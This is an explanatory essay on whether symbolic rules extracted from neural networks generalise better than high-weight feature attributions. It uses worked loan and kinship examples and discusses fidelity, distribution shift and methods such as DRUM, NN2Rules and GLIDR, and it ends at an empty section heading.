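# Do symbolic rules generalise better than high-weight feature attributions from neural networks?

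## The two kinds of explanation and what it means for each to generalise

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can read the weights as they would read written instructions. Since the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), researchers have tried to restate what a trained network does as rules. A rule pairs explicit conditions with a conclusion, such as "if A and B, predict positive", and anyone can apply it without the network. Another large body of work scores each input feature, or each internal part of the network, by how much it contributed to an output. In practice, people look at the highest-scoring features or parts.

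Advocates of rules argue that a network spreads what it has learned over many elements, so an explanation based on the largest ones fails on new inputs, while an explicit rule still works. Their opponents argue that a short rule leaves out evidence the network uses, and is no more reliable on inputs unlike the data it was derived from. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because "generalise" covers two different claims and "weight" covers at least three different numbers.

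### One loan decision, explained both ways

Take an invented bank that decides on loans from four yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady wage, has defaulted on an earlier loan, owns a home, and has held an account for more than five years. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The smallest possible neural network, a single unit, multiplies each fact by a learned weight and adds up the results:

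score = 2 × wage − 3 × default + 1 × home + 1 × account − 1.5

The network outputs "approve" if the score is above zero and "refuse" otherwise. Its weights here are 2, −3, 1 and 1, and they are the same for every applicant.

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that for a weighted sum whose features vary independently, this number is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, or wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). Suppose that 70% of the bank's past applicants had a steady wage, 20% a past default, 50% a home and 60% an old account. The average score is then 0.4, and an applicant's attributions add up to their score minus this average. Anna has a steady wage and an old account, but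 no past default and no home. Boris does irregular work, so he has no steady wage, but he has never defaulted and has both a home and an old account.

| | Wage | Default | Home | Account | Score (0.4 + sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Anna's attributions | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 1.5, approve |
| Boris's attributions | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.5, approve |

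The weight of −3 on default is the largest in size, but wage has the largest attribution for Boris, and wage and default tie for Anna. Attributions also depend on the population used to compute the averages. If 40% of past applicants had defaulted instead of 20%, Anna's clean record would have an attribution of +1.2, even with the network and her own data unchanged.

A model with thousands of features produces thousands of attributions, so people keep only the largest, and the result is a weight reading. If we keep only Boris's two largest attributions, his total is 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.6 = −0.4, which means "refuse", although the network's output for him is "approve".

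We can also explain the same network with a rule: if the applicant has a steady wage and no past default, predict "approve". The wage alone lifts the score to 0.5, and a home or an old account can only raise it. The rule's coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies, is 56% among past applicants (70% × 80%, if the four facts are independent). Its precision, the share of those inputs on which the network's output matches the rule's, is 100%. The rule is sound but not complete, because the network approves everyone the rule approves but also approves some applicants the rule misses, including Boris. If the bank wants an answer for everybody and adds "otherwise refuse", it gets Boris wrong in the same way the weight reading did. In a network this small, adding one more approval rule (no default, a home and an old account) is enough to reproduce the network exactly.

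### What a high weight can be a weight of

Each weight in the loan network applies to an input, whereas in networks built to learn rules, each weight applies to a candidate rule. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, set such weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce error. In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021), templates specify a set of candidate clauses, which are if-then rules, and the weights define a probability distribution over them. Training reduces a penalty for wrong conclusions, and a final rounding step turns the weights into a readable program. The meaning of a weight still depends on the design. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (2022) distinguishes weights for pairs of clauses, single clauses, and literals (the conditions inside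 a clause), so a weight of 0.9 can be the likelihood of any of the three.

Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, built a network of AND and OR gates for a text game in which the player searches connected rooms for a coin. They obtained its rules by "selecting high weighted connections". One rule, in plain words, is to take an exit that the player has neither visited nor originally come from. High weights and rules are hardly competing explanations here, since the high-weight connections make up the rule. Extracting the rule is still a way of reading the weights, though, and it loses whatever the dropped low-weight connections contributed.

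More often "high weight" refers to a high feature attribution, which usually comes from one of a few methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which randomly switches off parts of an input (words in a text, patches in an image) and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The coefficients of the sum are the attributions. For text and images LIME keeps only a fixed number of features, so its output is already a short list of weighted features.

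SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players that comes from game theory. For each feature, SHAP compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of that feature's value. It repeats the comparison for every subset of the other features (eight subsets when there are four features in all) and takes a weighted average of the differences. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs approximate the average.

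Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begins at a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it accumulates the output's sensitivity to each feature:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

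These methods can disagree about the same prediction. With a baseline of four noes, integrated gradients gives Anna's wage +2 and her account +1. It gives her clean record nothing, because "no default" is already part of the baseline, whereas SHAP gave it +0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley averaging gives each input half, and they concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

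Researchers who study the insides of networks assign the score to a component instead, which may be a neuron, a layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), or a circuit (a subnetwork). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that component attribution uses much the same techniques as feature attribution. Researchers disturb the component and measure how much the output changes. A high score identifies a component that matters to the output, but not which property of the input it responds to.

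### Where rules come from

Rules also have different origins, which determine whether there is a model for them to be faithful to. Rule extraction starts from a trained network. Some methods, called decompositional, use the network's internals. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, convert a network's parameters into a list of rules and show that the list gives the same prediction as the network on any input. Pedagogical methods, in the taxonomy that Zhou (2004) adopts in *Rule Extraction*, treat the network as opaque. They query it with many inputs and fit rules or a decision tree to the outputs. Each path through the tree from the first question to a prediction is one rule.

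For the loan network, reading the internals means doing the sum above, and querying means submitting all sixteen possible applicants and looking for a pattern. Both approaches give the same result. Nobody can submit every possible image or text, so for those networks, what a pedagogical method finds depends on which inputs someone submits.

Other rules are learned without a network. An algorithm can learn a rule list directly from records of who repaid, and *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) reviews several families of such algorithms. We can measure how often these rules are right, but not how well they match a model, because there is no model they explain. Networks built to learn rules fall between the two cases. They learn from data, but the readable program they produce is a rounded version of their weights, and rounding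 can change outputs.

A rule can also explain a single prediction. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes the strict form for decision trees, called a sufficient reason. This is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the remaining features are. Anna's wage and clean record would be one for the loan network. The rules in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), also called anchors, relax the guarantee to a high probability. One example, from lending data, predicts a bad loan if the applicant's credit score is 649 or lower. The conditions of such a rule mark exactly where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a local attribution has no such boundary, and Anna's four numbers don't show which other applicants they describe.

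### Two measures, two claims

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation predicts the same output as the model it explains. Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model or rule set gives the correct answer, whatever the output of the explained model. In Zhou's notation, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the correct answer, over a set of test inputs:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

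task accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

Suppose the bank opens a branch in another town, where repayment happens to correlate with home ownership, and four people apply. Rule A, the rule from before, approves anyone who has a wage and no default, and refuses everyone else. Rule B, which comes from local repayment records, approves home owners and refuses everyone else.

| Applicant | Network | Correct answer | Rule A | Rule B |
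|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage, no default, no home, new account | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Wage, no default, no home, old account | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Wage, past default, home, old account | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| No wage, past default, no home, new account | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Rule A has 100% fidelity and 25% task accuracy, while Rule B has 25% fidelity and 100% task accuracy. On any input where the network errs, a rule can match the network or the correct answer, but not both. So, as Zhou notes, a rule set with perfect fidelity has the same accuracy as the network.

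Fidelity and task accuracy can differ more when the network is wrong more often. On a yes/no task, rules with 95% fidelity to a network that is itself 95% accurate must have a task accuracy between 90% and 100%. If the network is only 60% accurate, rules with the same fidelity must have a task accuracy between 55% and 65%.

"Rules generalise better" can therefore mean that rules keep predicting the network's output on new inputs (fidelity) or that they keep solving the task (accuracy). Zhou argues that someone who wants to understand a network should judge rules by fidelity and ignore accuracy, while someone who wants a readable replacement for it should judge them by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies this argument to current methods and concludes that if the aim is to understand the network, rules that generalise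 better than it does are a bad result, because they may hide its limitations.

What the rules should be compared with also depends on the claim. Rules and feature attributions can both be used to predict the network's output, so they can be compared on that task. A list of attributions can't decide on loans, because it only describes an output that something else has to produce, so on that task the rules should be compared with the network itself.

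Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or explain a model and those it receives later, which are then called out-of-distribution. Among the bank's original applicants, Rule A disagrees with the network only about people in Boris's position, who make up 7% of the total, so its fidelity is 93%. Suppose the bank then advertises to pensioners, of whom 10% have a steady wage, 20% a past default, 90% a home and 90% an old account. People in Boris's position become 58% of applicants, and fidelity drops to 42%, although the network and the rule are unchanged. Without its "otherwise refuse" clause, the rule keeps a precision of 100%, but its coverage shrinks from 56% to 8%. A weight reading that keeps only the attributions of wage and default, computed from the original averages, gives the same answer as Rule A for every possible applicant, so its fidelity falls equally.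 In this example, fidelity falls because both explanations leave out evidence, regardless of whether they use numbers or a rule.

A fidelity figure thus means little without knowing which inputs it was measured on. Bewley adds a complication for systems that act in sequence, such as a program that drives a car. One can measure agreement in the situations that arise when the network drives or in those that arise when the rules drive. These situations diverge, because one different turn of the wheel puts the car on a different stretch of road.

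A rule can also match the network on familiar inputs for the wrong reason. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, the agreement in outputs that Zhou's formula measures, from internal fidelity, the agreement in how the two models reach those outputs, which is much harder to assess. A common approach is to compare how the two models rank the features by importance. If the wage earners and the long-standing customers in the bank's records were exactly the same people, the rule "old account and no default" would match the network on every record, but it would go wrong on the first wage earner with a clean record who had just opened an account.

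## The case for rules: learned weights are spread out, so reading the largest ones misleads

A network's output depends on a total of contributions from many weights, and training measures only how far that output is from the correct answer. Two sets of weights that give the same total on every training example therefore have the same training error, even if the individual weights contribute different amounts.

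Suppose a network adds up the weights of the candidate rules that fire, meaning the rules whose conditions an input meets, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 0.35. Two of the rules always fire together in the training data. Their weights could be 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.4, and together they would add 0.4 to the total in each case. Which split training produces depends on things such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights. A common penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, favours the even split, because 0.2² + 0.2² is 0.08 while 0.4² is 0.16.

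With an even split, neither rule is enough for a "yes" by itself. Someone who sees that the first rule has a large weight may record it as "if A, predict yes", and whenever that rule predicts "yes" on the training data, so does the network. The mismatch appears only on later inputs, where one rule fires without the other. Advocates of rules conclude that the largest weights may not give a sufficient reason for any prediction. A properly extracted rule does, so it still describes the network after a distribution shift.

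Kimura and colleagues read their text-game rules off high-weight connections and don't make this argument. Their reported scores on unseen games come from the trained network with all its weights, so they don't test whether the rules alone would do as well. The argument draws more on research on knowledge graphs, which are stores of facts that each link two things by a relation ("Ada is the sister of Ben"). In *DRUM*, Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) presented a network that learns rules over such graphs and warned that in earlier designs "confidence values are not a direct indicator of rule importance".

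### Ten rules that weigh 0.1 each

Suppose ten candidate rules weigh 0.1 each and the threshold is still 0.35. The weights of three firing rules add up to 0.3 and those of four add up to 0.4, so the network outputs "yes" exactly when at least four of the ten fire. No single rule, pair or trio is sufficient for a "yes".

A simple way to extract rules is to choose a cut-off and keep every rule whose weight is above it. Here, a cut-off of 0.35 keeps no rules, though it seems a natural choice because a rule above it would produce a "yes" on its own. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 keeps all ten rules, and each then wrongly gives a "yes" when it fires alone. Because the weights are equal, any other cut-off also keeps either all the rules or none.

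The damage this does depends on the inputs. In the table below, we assume that the ten rules fire independently and that the empty rule set always outputs "no".

| How often each rule fires | Network outputs "yes" | Fidelity of the empty rule set | Fidelity of the ten separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% of inputs | 1% | 99% | 36% |

The ten extracted rules have a fidelity of 83% when tested on inputs of the first kind, which may well seem good enough, but fidelity drops to 36% if later inputs are of the second kind. The empty rule set is useless on the first kind but matches the network almost perfectly on the second, only because the network almost always outputs "no" there.

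This network can be described exactly by 210 rules, one for each possible set of four conditions, or by the single rule "if at least four of these ten fire, predict yes". But the full list of ten weights, together with the threshold, is also exact. The error comes from applying the cut-off to each weight separately, although the network uses only their sum.

### Spread and concentrated weights in trained networks

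Training sometimes concentrates the weights instead. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023) describes a game-playing agent, NUDGE, that learned weights for ten action rules. During training, the weights became concentrated on fewer rules, and the four redundant rules ended up with low weights. Dropping the low weights probably loses little in a case like this, but the example covers only one game and ten rules.

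In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) found that much more of a rule-based classifier's accuracy comes from the weights. When they fixed a set of random rules and trained only the weights, the classifier was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner (one that learns its rules by gradient descent) in their comparison. An extraction that keeps the rules' conditions but discards their weights may therefore lose most of what training achieved.

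Their own system, FLARE, adds up points from many rules, and one of their examples shows that the largest contribution may not determine the prediction. The task is to predict from census-style data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A positive score means "no more than $50,000". For a 27-year-old with a master's degree, the score starts at −1.13. The largest contribution is +1.79, from a rule about the person's position in the household, and a rule about postgraduate education contributes −0.73. These bring the score to −0.07, which would predict an income above $50,000. The final score is 2.85, because rules about age, sex, marital status and working hours add points, as do 28 rules that barely apply to this person but together contribute about 0.5.

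*Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) reports that converting weights into rules by a cut-off can fail when there are many classes. The study's networks have layers that behave approximately like ANDs and ORs, and a step after training turns their weights into strict logic. This worked when there were few classes. Beyond 20 classes, the step no longer produced perfect rules because it could not keep the classes mutually exclusive, so one input could satisfy the rules for several classes at once. The paper identifies this step as the bottleneck of the whole method.

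### How a wrong rule gets a high score

In the examples so far, each rule had its own weight. Networks for knowledge graphs usually have too many possible rules for that. Their rules are chains of relations that lead from one entity to another, such as "x is the brother of someone who is the mother of y, so x is an uncle of y". With 12 relations and chains of three steps, there are 12³ = 1,728 possible rules for each conclusion. Neural-LP, a system from 2017, and the simplest version of DRUM instead learn one weight for each relation at each step, which makes 36 weights. A rule's score is the product of the weights along its chain.

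This means rules can't have independent scores. In an invented example of two-step rules for "uncle", "brother" has a weight of 0.6 and "husband" 0.4 at the first step, and "mother" has 0.6 and "aunt" 0.4 at the second.

| Rule: x is an uncle of y if x is ... | Score | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| the brother of y's mother | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | yes |
| the husband of y's mother | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | no, x is usually y's father |
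| the brother of y's aunt | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | not always, x may be y's father |
| the husband of y's aunt | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |

The two correct rules share no relation, and any weights that give both a positive score also give the two mixtures a positive score. One of the mixtures, which labels fathers as uncles, ranks above a correct rule.

Sadeghian and colleagues prove that this is general for rules of equal length. If we replace any rule's relations, one at a time, with the highest-weight relation for each step, the score never falls and we end at the top-scoring rule. Doing this from two different rules gives a series that connects them through the top rule. Neighbours in the series differ by one relation, and every rule scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of the two we began with. So if a graph has only two valid three-step rules and they share no relation, a network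 that learns both must also learn at least two wrong ones with substantial scores.

The full version of DRUM avoids this by using several sub-models, each with its own weights, and adding their scores. One sub-model can learn "brother of the mother" and another "husband of the aunt", so the mixtures score zero. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that, with enough sub-models, the network can represent any set of rules with any scores.

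Two computer science students checked the rules that Neural-LP and DRUM produced from a set of 28,356 facts about family relationships. Without knowing which system had produced which list, they went down the rules in order of score and marked the first wrong one. For "father", Neural-LP's list had 2 correct rules before the first error and DRUM's had 5. For "sister" the figures were 3 and 10, and for "uncle" both were 6. Neural-LP's second-ranked rule for "son" was that a person's brother is their son. It shares the relation "brother" with the correct top-ranked rule, that the brother of someone's son is also their son.

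The developers of one of the systems ran this small test, which measured whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the network. If the network does predict sons from brothers, the absurd rule correctly describes the network's mistake.

### Soundness, completeness and a network that counts

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, complained that developers of rule learners often claim without justification that the extracted rules explain the model, and judge the rules by looking at them. They proposed two formal requirements. Extracted rules are sound if they never derive anything that the model does not predict, and complete if they derive everything that the model predicts. Both requirements must hold on every possible dataset, which is much stricter than high fidelity on one set of inputs. Rules that meet both therefore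 match the model after any distribution shift. They showed that the rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to DRUM and illustrates the two failures with a medical model. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. If the extracted rules are incomplete, they may not lead to this prediction, which leaves a doctor without an explanation. An unsound rule, such as "anyone with a symptom of a disease has that disease", would also imply that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model never predicted.

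To see why rules from DRUM can fail, we need to know exactly what the network computes. For a possible fact that links entity s to entity t, Wang and colleagues show that the network's total is

total(s, t) = Σᵣ weight(r) × matches(r, s, t)

where r runs over all the chain rules for that conclusion and matches(r, s, t) is the number of different ways in which the graph satisfies the rule's conditions between s and t. The network predicts the fact if the total exceeds a threshold β. To extract rules, the standard method computes a score for each rule by multiplying the weights along its chain and adding up the products from all the sub-models. It keeps the rules that score above a cut-off γ. (A rule shorter than the maximum length can appear in several positions, and the method takes the best one.)

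So the network counts how many times a rule matches, whereas an ordinary rule needs only one match. In a simple example from the paper, only one rule has any weight: x has disease y if x has been in contact with someone who has y. Its weight is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. One contact with flu gives a total of 1 and two give a total of 2, so the network predicts flu for Alice only if she has been in contact with at least two people who have it. The rule's score is 1, so a cut-off of 1.5 discards it and leaves the prediction unexplained. A cut-off below 1 keeps the rule, which then predicts flu for everyone with at least one infected contact. The ten-rule example has the same problem, but here a single rule causes it by matching more than once.

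Two theorems generalise this point, the first of which concerns soundness. If the cut-off γ is at least as high as the threshold β, the extracted rules are always sound, because a single match of any rule above the cut-off takes the total past the threshold. But for some models, the extracted rules are unsound at every cut-off below β.

The other theorem is that for some DRUM models, no set of rules in plain Datalog, a standard language for if-then rules over facts, is both sound and complete. The contact model is an example, because plain Datalog cannot require two variables to stand for different people. In the rule "x has been in contact with z₁, who has y, and with z₂, who has y", z₁ and z₂ could both be Bob, so any such rule that fires for two infected contacts also fires for one. Since this limitation comes from the rule language, choosing a better cut-off cannot fix it.

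Wang and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice. They trained DRUM on 12 benchmark datasets, using chains of at most two steps and three sub-models, and set the cut-off equal to the prediction threshold, the lowest value that guarantees soundness. With thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, the extracted rules derived at most 6.25% of the facts the network predicted, and in 5 of the 48 combinations of dataset and threshold they derived none.

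These figures are probably the best evidence for the spread-weights argument. If the extracted rules fail to derive a predicted fact, every contribution to that fact's total was too small to pass the threshold alone. So for more than 93% of the predictions, the network added up contributions that were each insufficient, as in the ten-rule example. This happened even with a threshold of 0.0001, which many single rules might have been expected to pass.

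But selecting elements one at a time by a cut-off caused the failure, and would have done so whether the selected elements were written as rules or as a list of numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that rules beat weights in general. The explanations that failed were themselves sound rules, yet they accounted for almost nothing. DRUM is also unusual because researchers designed its weights to correspond to candidate rules, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no weight for "if A and B, predict positive". Whether such classifiers, or the transformers behind language models, spread their evidence in a similar way would have to be tested separately.

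### Rules that count, and networks that don't

One way to repair the mismatch is to use rules that can count. Wang and colleagues add conditions that two variables must stand for different entities. The rule for the contact model becomes "x has y if x has been in contact with z₁ and z₂, both of whom have y, and z₁ is not z₂". Each rule can count only up to a fixed limit, which is enough because further matches make no difference once a chain has matched often enough to pass the threshold β unaided. The number of matches needed is β divided by the chain's weight, rounded down, plus one. This is 2 for the contact model and 4 for weights of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.35. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm always extracts a sound and complete set of counting rules.

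The algorithm needs a lot of computation because it goes through every combination of counts for every possible chain. With 12 relations, each of which can run in either direction, there are 24 chains of one step and 576 of two steps. Even if each chain could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations for each conclusion, a number with 181 digits. Wang and colleagues accept that the method may be impractical and that rules with so many conditions are hard to read.

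They also offer a faster method for cases where the dataset is fixed. It takes each fact that the network predicts, counts the chains that lead to it, and writes a rule with those counts. This took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The resulting rules are sound on any data, but they are guaranteed to be complete only on the dataset from which the method derived them, so they generalise only in part. On a new graph, they will never derive a fact that the network doesn't predict, but they may leave any number of its new predictions unexplained.

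The alternative is to change the network, as Wang and colleagues did with MMDRUM, a restricted version of DRUM that takes the largest contribution wherever the original takes a sum. The plain rules that score above the threshold are then sound and complete, with no counting. Reading off the highest weights is exactly right for this network because its output depends only on the highest. If the ten-rule network worked this way, weights of 0.1 could never produce a "yes", and training would have to raise at least one rule's weight above 0.35.

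However, MMDRUM can express fewer kinds of rules than DRUM and was less accurate overall. It cannot require two separate links between the same pair of entities, as in "x is a citizen of y if x was born in y and lives in y". Tena Cucala and colleagues had earlier made a comparable change to Neural-LP, which guaranteed sound and complete rules with about the same accuracy as the original on several benchmarks. Both results suggest that the spread of weights is partly a design choice. Developers who want readable rules can build a network that has to concentrate its evidence, if they decide to do so before training.

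Removing the counting of paths solves only part of the problem. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, blame this counting for much of the difficulty of extracting correct rules from Neural-LP and DRUM. Their system, GLIDR, keeps its degree of belief in each entity between 0 and 1, so extra matches can't accumulate once its weights have settled into a definite rule. But the weights don't always settle, because GLIDR learns a distribution over all the relations that could fill each condition in a rule, and training may leave that distribution divided between two or more relations.

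One rule that Johnson and colleagues extracted for "niece" can never recognise the niece of an aunt. It requires that x is the niece of some third person, that y is the aunt or uncle of x, and that y is the third person's brother, and therefore male. The weight for the second condition was split between "aunt" and "uncle", so the extraction method kept both. They read the rule as a compromise between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts. Keeping only the relation with the highest weight would have given a tidier rule, but it would have hidden that the network gave weight to both. Johnson and colleagues tried several ways of turning such weights into rules, and none worked best for every rule.

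## The case for weights: short rules leave out evidence the network uses

Opponents of rules also argue from the fact that a network adds up many contributions. If the output depends only on a weighted sum, the complete list of weights and the threshold give the right output on every input, however unlike the training data it is. A short rule mentions only a few contributions, so when the others decide the outcome, it either doesn't apply or gives the wrong answer.

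### One count or 210 rules

It takes all 210 plain if-then rules to reproduce the network from the previous section, which outputs "yes" when at least four of ten conditions hold. If an input meets exactly four conditions, a rule that correctly fires on it must require all four, because a rule that left one out would also fire on some input that meets only three. Each set of four therefore needs its own rule. Reproducing a network that outputs "yes" when at least ten of twenty conditions hold would take 184,756 rules.

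Someone who wants a short explanation could keep just one of the 210 rules. That rule would never be wrong, but it would cover only about 8% of the network's "yes" outputs if each condition holds independently on half of all inputs, and less than 1% if each holds on a tenth.

However, the number of rules depends on the language we write them in. The single counting rule that replaces all 210 is an M-of-N rule ("if at least M of these N conditions hold"). It is also a list of weights, since it gives each condition a weight of 1 and sets the threshold at M. When the weights are unequal, we can write the rule with points. For example, we can give an applicant 3 points for having no past default, 2 for a steady wage, 1 for a home and 1 for an old account, and approve anyone with at least 5. This rule is also a list of weights, and it makes the same decision as the loan network from the first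 section for all sixteen possible applicants.

The argument for weights is strongest for models that simply add up weighted features. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so a list with one number per feature may not reproduce the output. The complete set of weights reproduces it exactly because it is the network itself, but for the same reason it explains little to a reader.

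### Shortened lists of weights and shortened lists of rules

The weight reading was wrong about Boris's loan because it left out his home and his account and then counted them as zero. In the points version, these two facts can add at most 2 points. A more careful weight reading would keep the two large weights and state this margin. An applicant with a wage and a clean record has at least 5 points and is certain to be approved, while one with a past default has at most 4 and is certain to be refused. Boris has between 3 and 5, so the shortened list correctly leaves his case open. The rule "wage and no default" also leaves it open, unless someone adds "otherwise refuse". The error comes from truncation, which means dropping part of an explanation and then using the rest as if it were complete.

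Rule extraction also truncates, and Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, makes it possible to measure what is lost. For each unit, the algorithm goes through the features in a fixed order and adds up the weights of particular feature values until the total must pass the threshold, whatever the remaining features are. Those values become the conditions of a rule. The algorithm then combines the rules of all the units, layer by layer. The full list of rules always matches the network, even under distribution shift.

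The full list can also be very long. Lal and Mithal therefore tested a shortened version, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. They used four public datasets and small networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The second column below gives the number of weights and thresholds in such a network.

| Task | Numbers in the network | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
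|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 277 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 199 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 193 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptability of cars | 157 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For the income task, an exact translation turns 277 numbers into 12,802 rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rules because, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge, the fixed order of features splits some rules into several longer ones. Still, the full list has about seven times as many rules as the training data has distinct positive examples.

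The last column matters most to anyone using the rules to find a network's faults. For nursery admissions, the shortened list leaves out only 38 of the 280 rules and agrees with the network on 98.5% of test cases, but where the network is wrong, the list agrees with it only about half the time. No training example needed the dropped rules, so they apply to unfamiliar combinations of features, where the network probably also makes many of its mistakes. The two low figures are consistent with 17 out of 32 and 7 out of 13, so they may rest on few cases. Lal and Mithal's conclusion that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to read still seems too generous if the purpose is debugging.

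### Why rounding weights into logic fails

Other methods avoid long lists by rounding the weights. The bird classifier in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* is a neural DNF model. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing logic as an OR of several ANDs. Each unit receives 1 for true and −1 for false and computes

output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

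Tanh squeezes the total into the range −1 to 1, and a positive output counts as true. The unit behaves roughly like an AND when δ is 1 and like an OR when δ is −1. For example, with three weights of 1 and δ = 1, β is −2. The unit is then an exact AND, because the total is 1 if all three inputs are true and −1 or less if any is false.

Now suppose the weights for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1. β is again −2, but the total is positive whenever A is true along with at least one of B and C, so the unit computes "A and (B or C)". To extract a rule, the method picks a cut-off, sets every weight above it to 6 (or −6 if the weight is negative) and removes the rest. No cut-off gives the correct rule, because one below 1 gives "A and B and C", which is too strict, and one between 1 and 3 gives "A", which is too lenient.

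In the bird experiment, the network predicted the species from attributes such as beak colour. The task was easy because the researchers had cleaned the data so that all birds of a species had the same attributes. The scores below are averages over the test birds. For each bird, the output scores 1 if it is the right species alone, and less if it includes other species.

| Number of species | Trained network | After pruning and retraining | Extracted rules |
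|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.225 |

Pruning removes weights that have little effect on performance, and here it lowered accuracy by at most a few points. Most of the loss came from applying the cut-off. The trained network classified every test bird correctly, so the fall in the last column is a loss of fidelity as well as accuracy.

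This result supports the case for weights less than it might seem to, because the conversion from weights missed rules that solved the task for 50 and 100 species. FastLAS, a program that learns rules from data without a network, found perfect rules for up to 100 species but ran out of memory at 200.

Baugh, Perreault and Baugh (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, trace part of the loss to units that encode nested rules, like the one in the example above. They split each such unit into smaller independent ones, such as "A and B" and "A and C" in the example, and the extracted rules then perform more like the original network. Ordinary rules can therefore express some of the evidence that thresholding loses, if the extraction method takes into account how the weights work together.

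GLIDR has a similar problem. Johnson and colleagues found no extraction heuristic that was best for every rule, and they tested one of theirs on three datasets. For each condition in a rule, this heuristic keeps relations in order of weight, highest first, until they account for a quarter of the total weight, so it can discard up to three quarters. The table shows the share of queries for which the right answer ranked first.

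| Dataset | All weights | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Kinship terms in an Aboriginal community | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| Medical concepts | 87.8% | 71.2% |

These figures measure task accuracy, so they don't show how often the rules agree with the network. On the kinship and medical data, the extracted rules still beat the other purely rule-based learners in the comparison, even though those learners kept all their weights. But GLIDR's extracted rules still used some weights. GLIDR learns eight rules for each relation and ranks answers by a weighted sum of the rules' scores, and Johnson and colleagues kept that sum when they tested the extracted rules.

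### Richer rules, or weights that are easier to round

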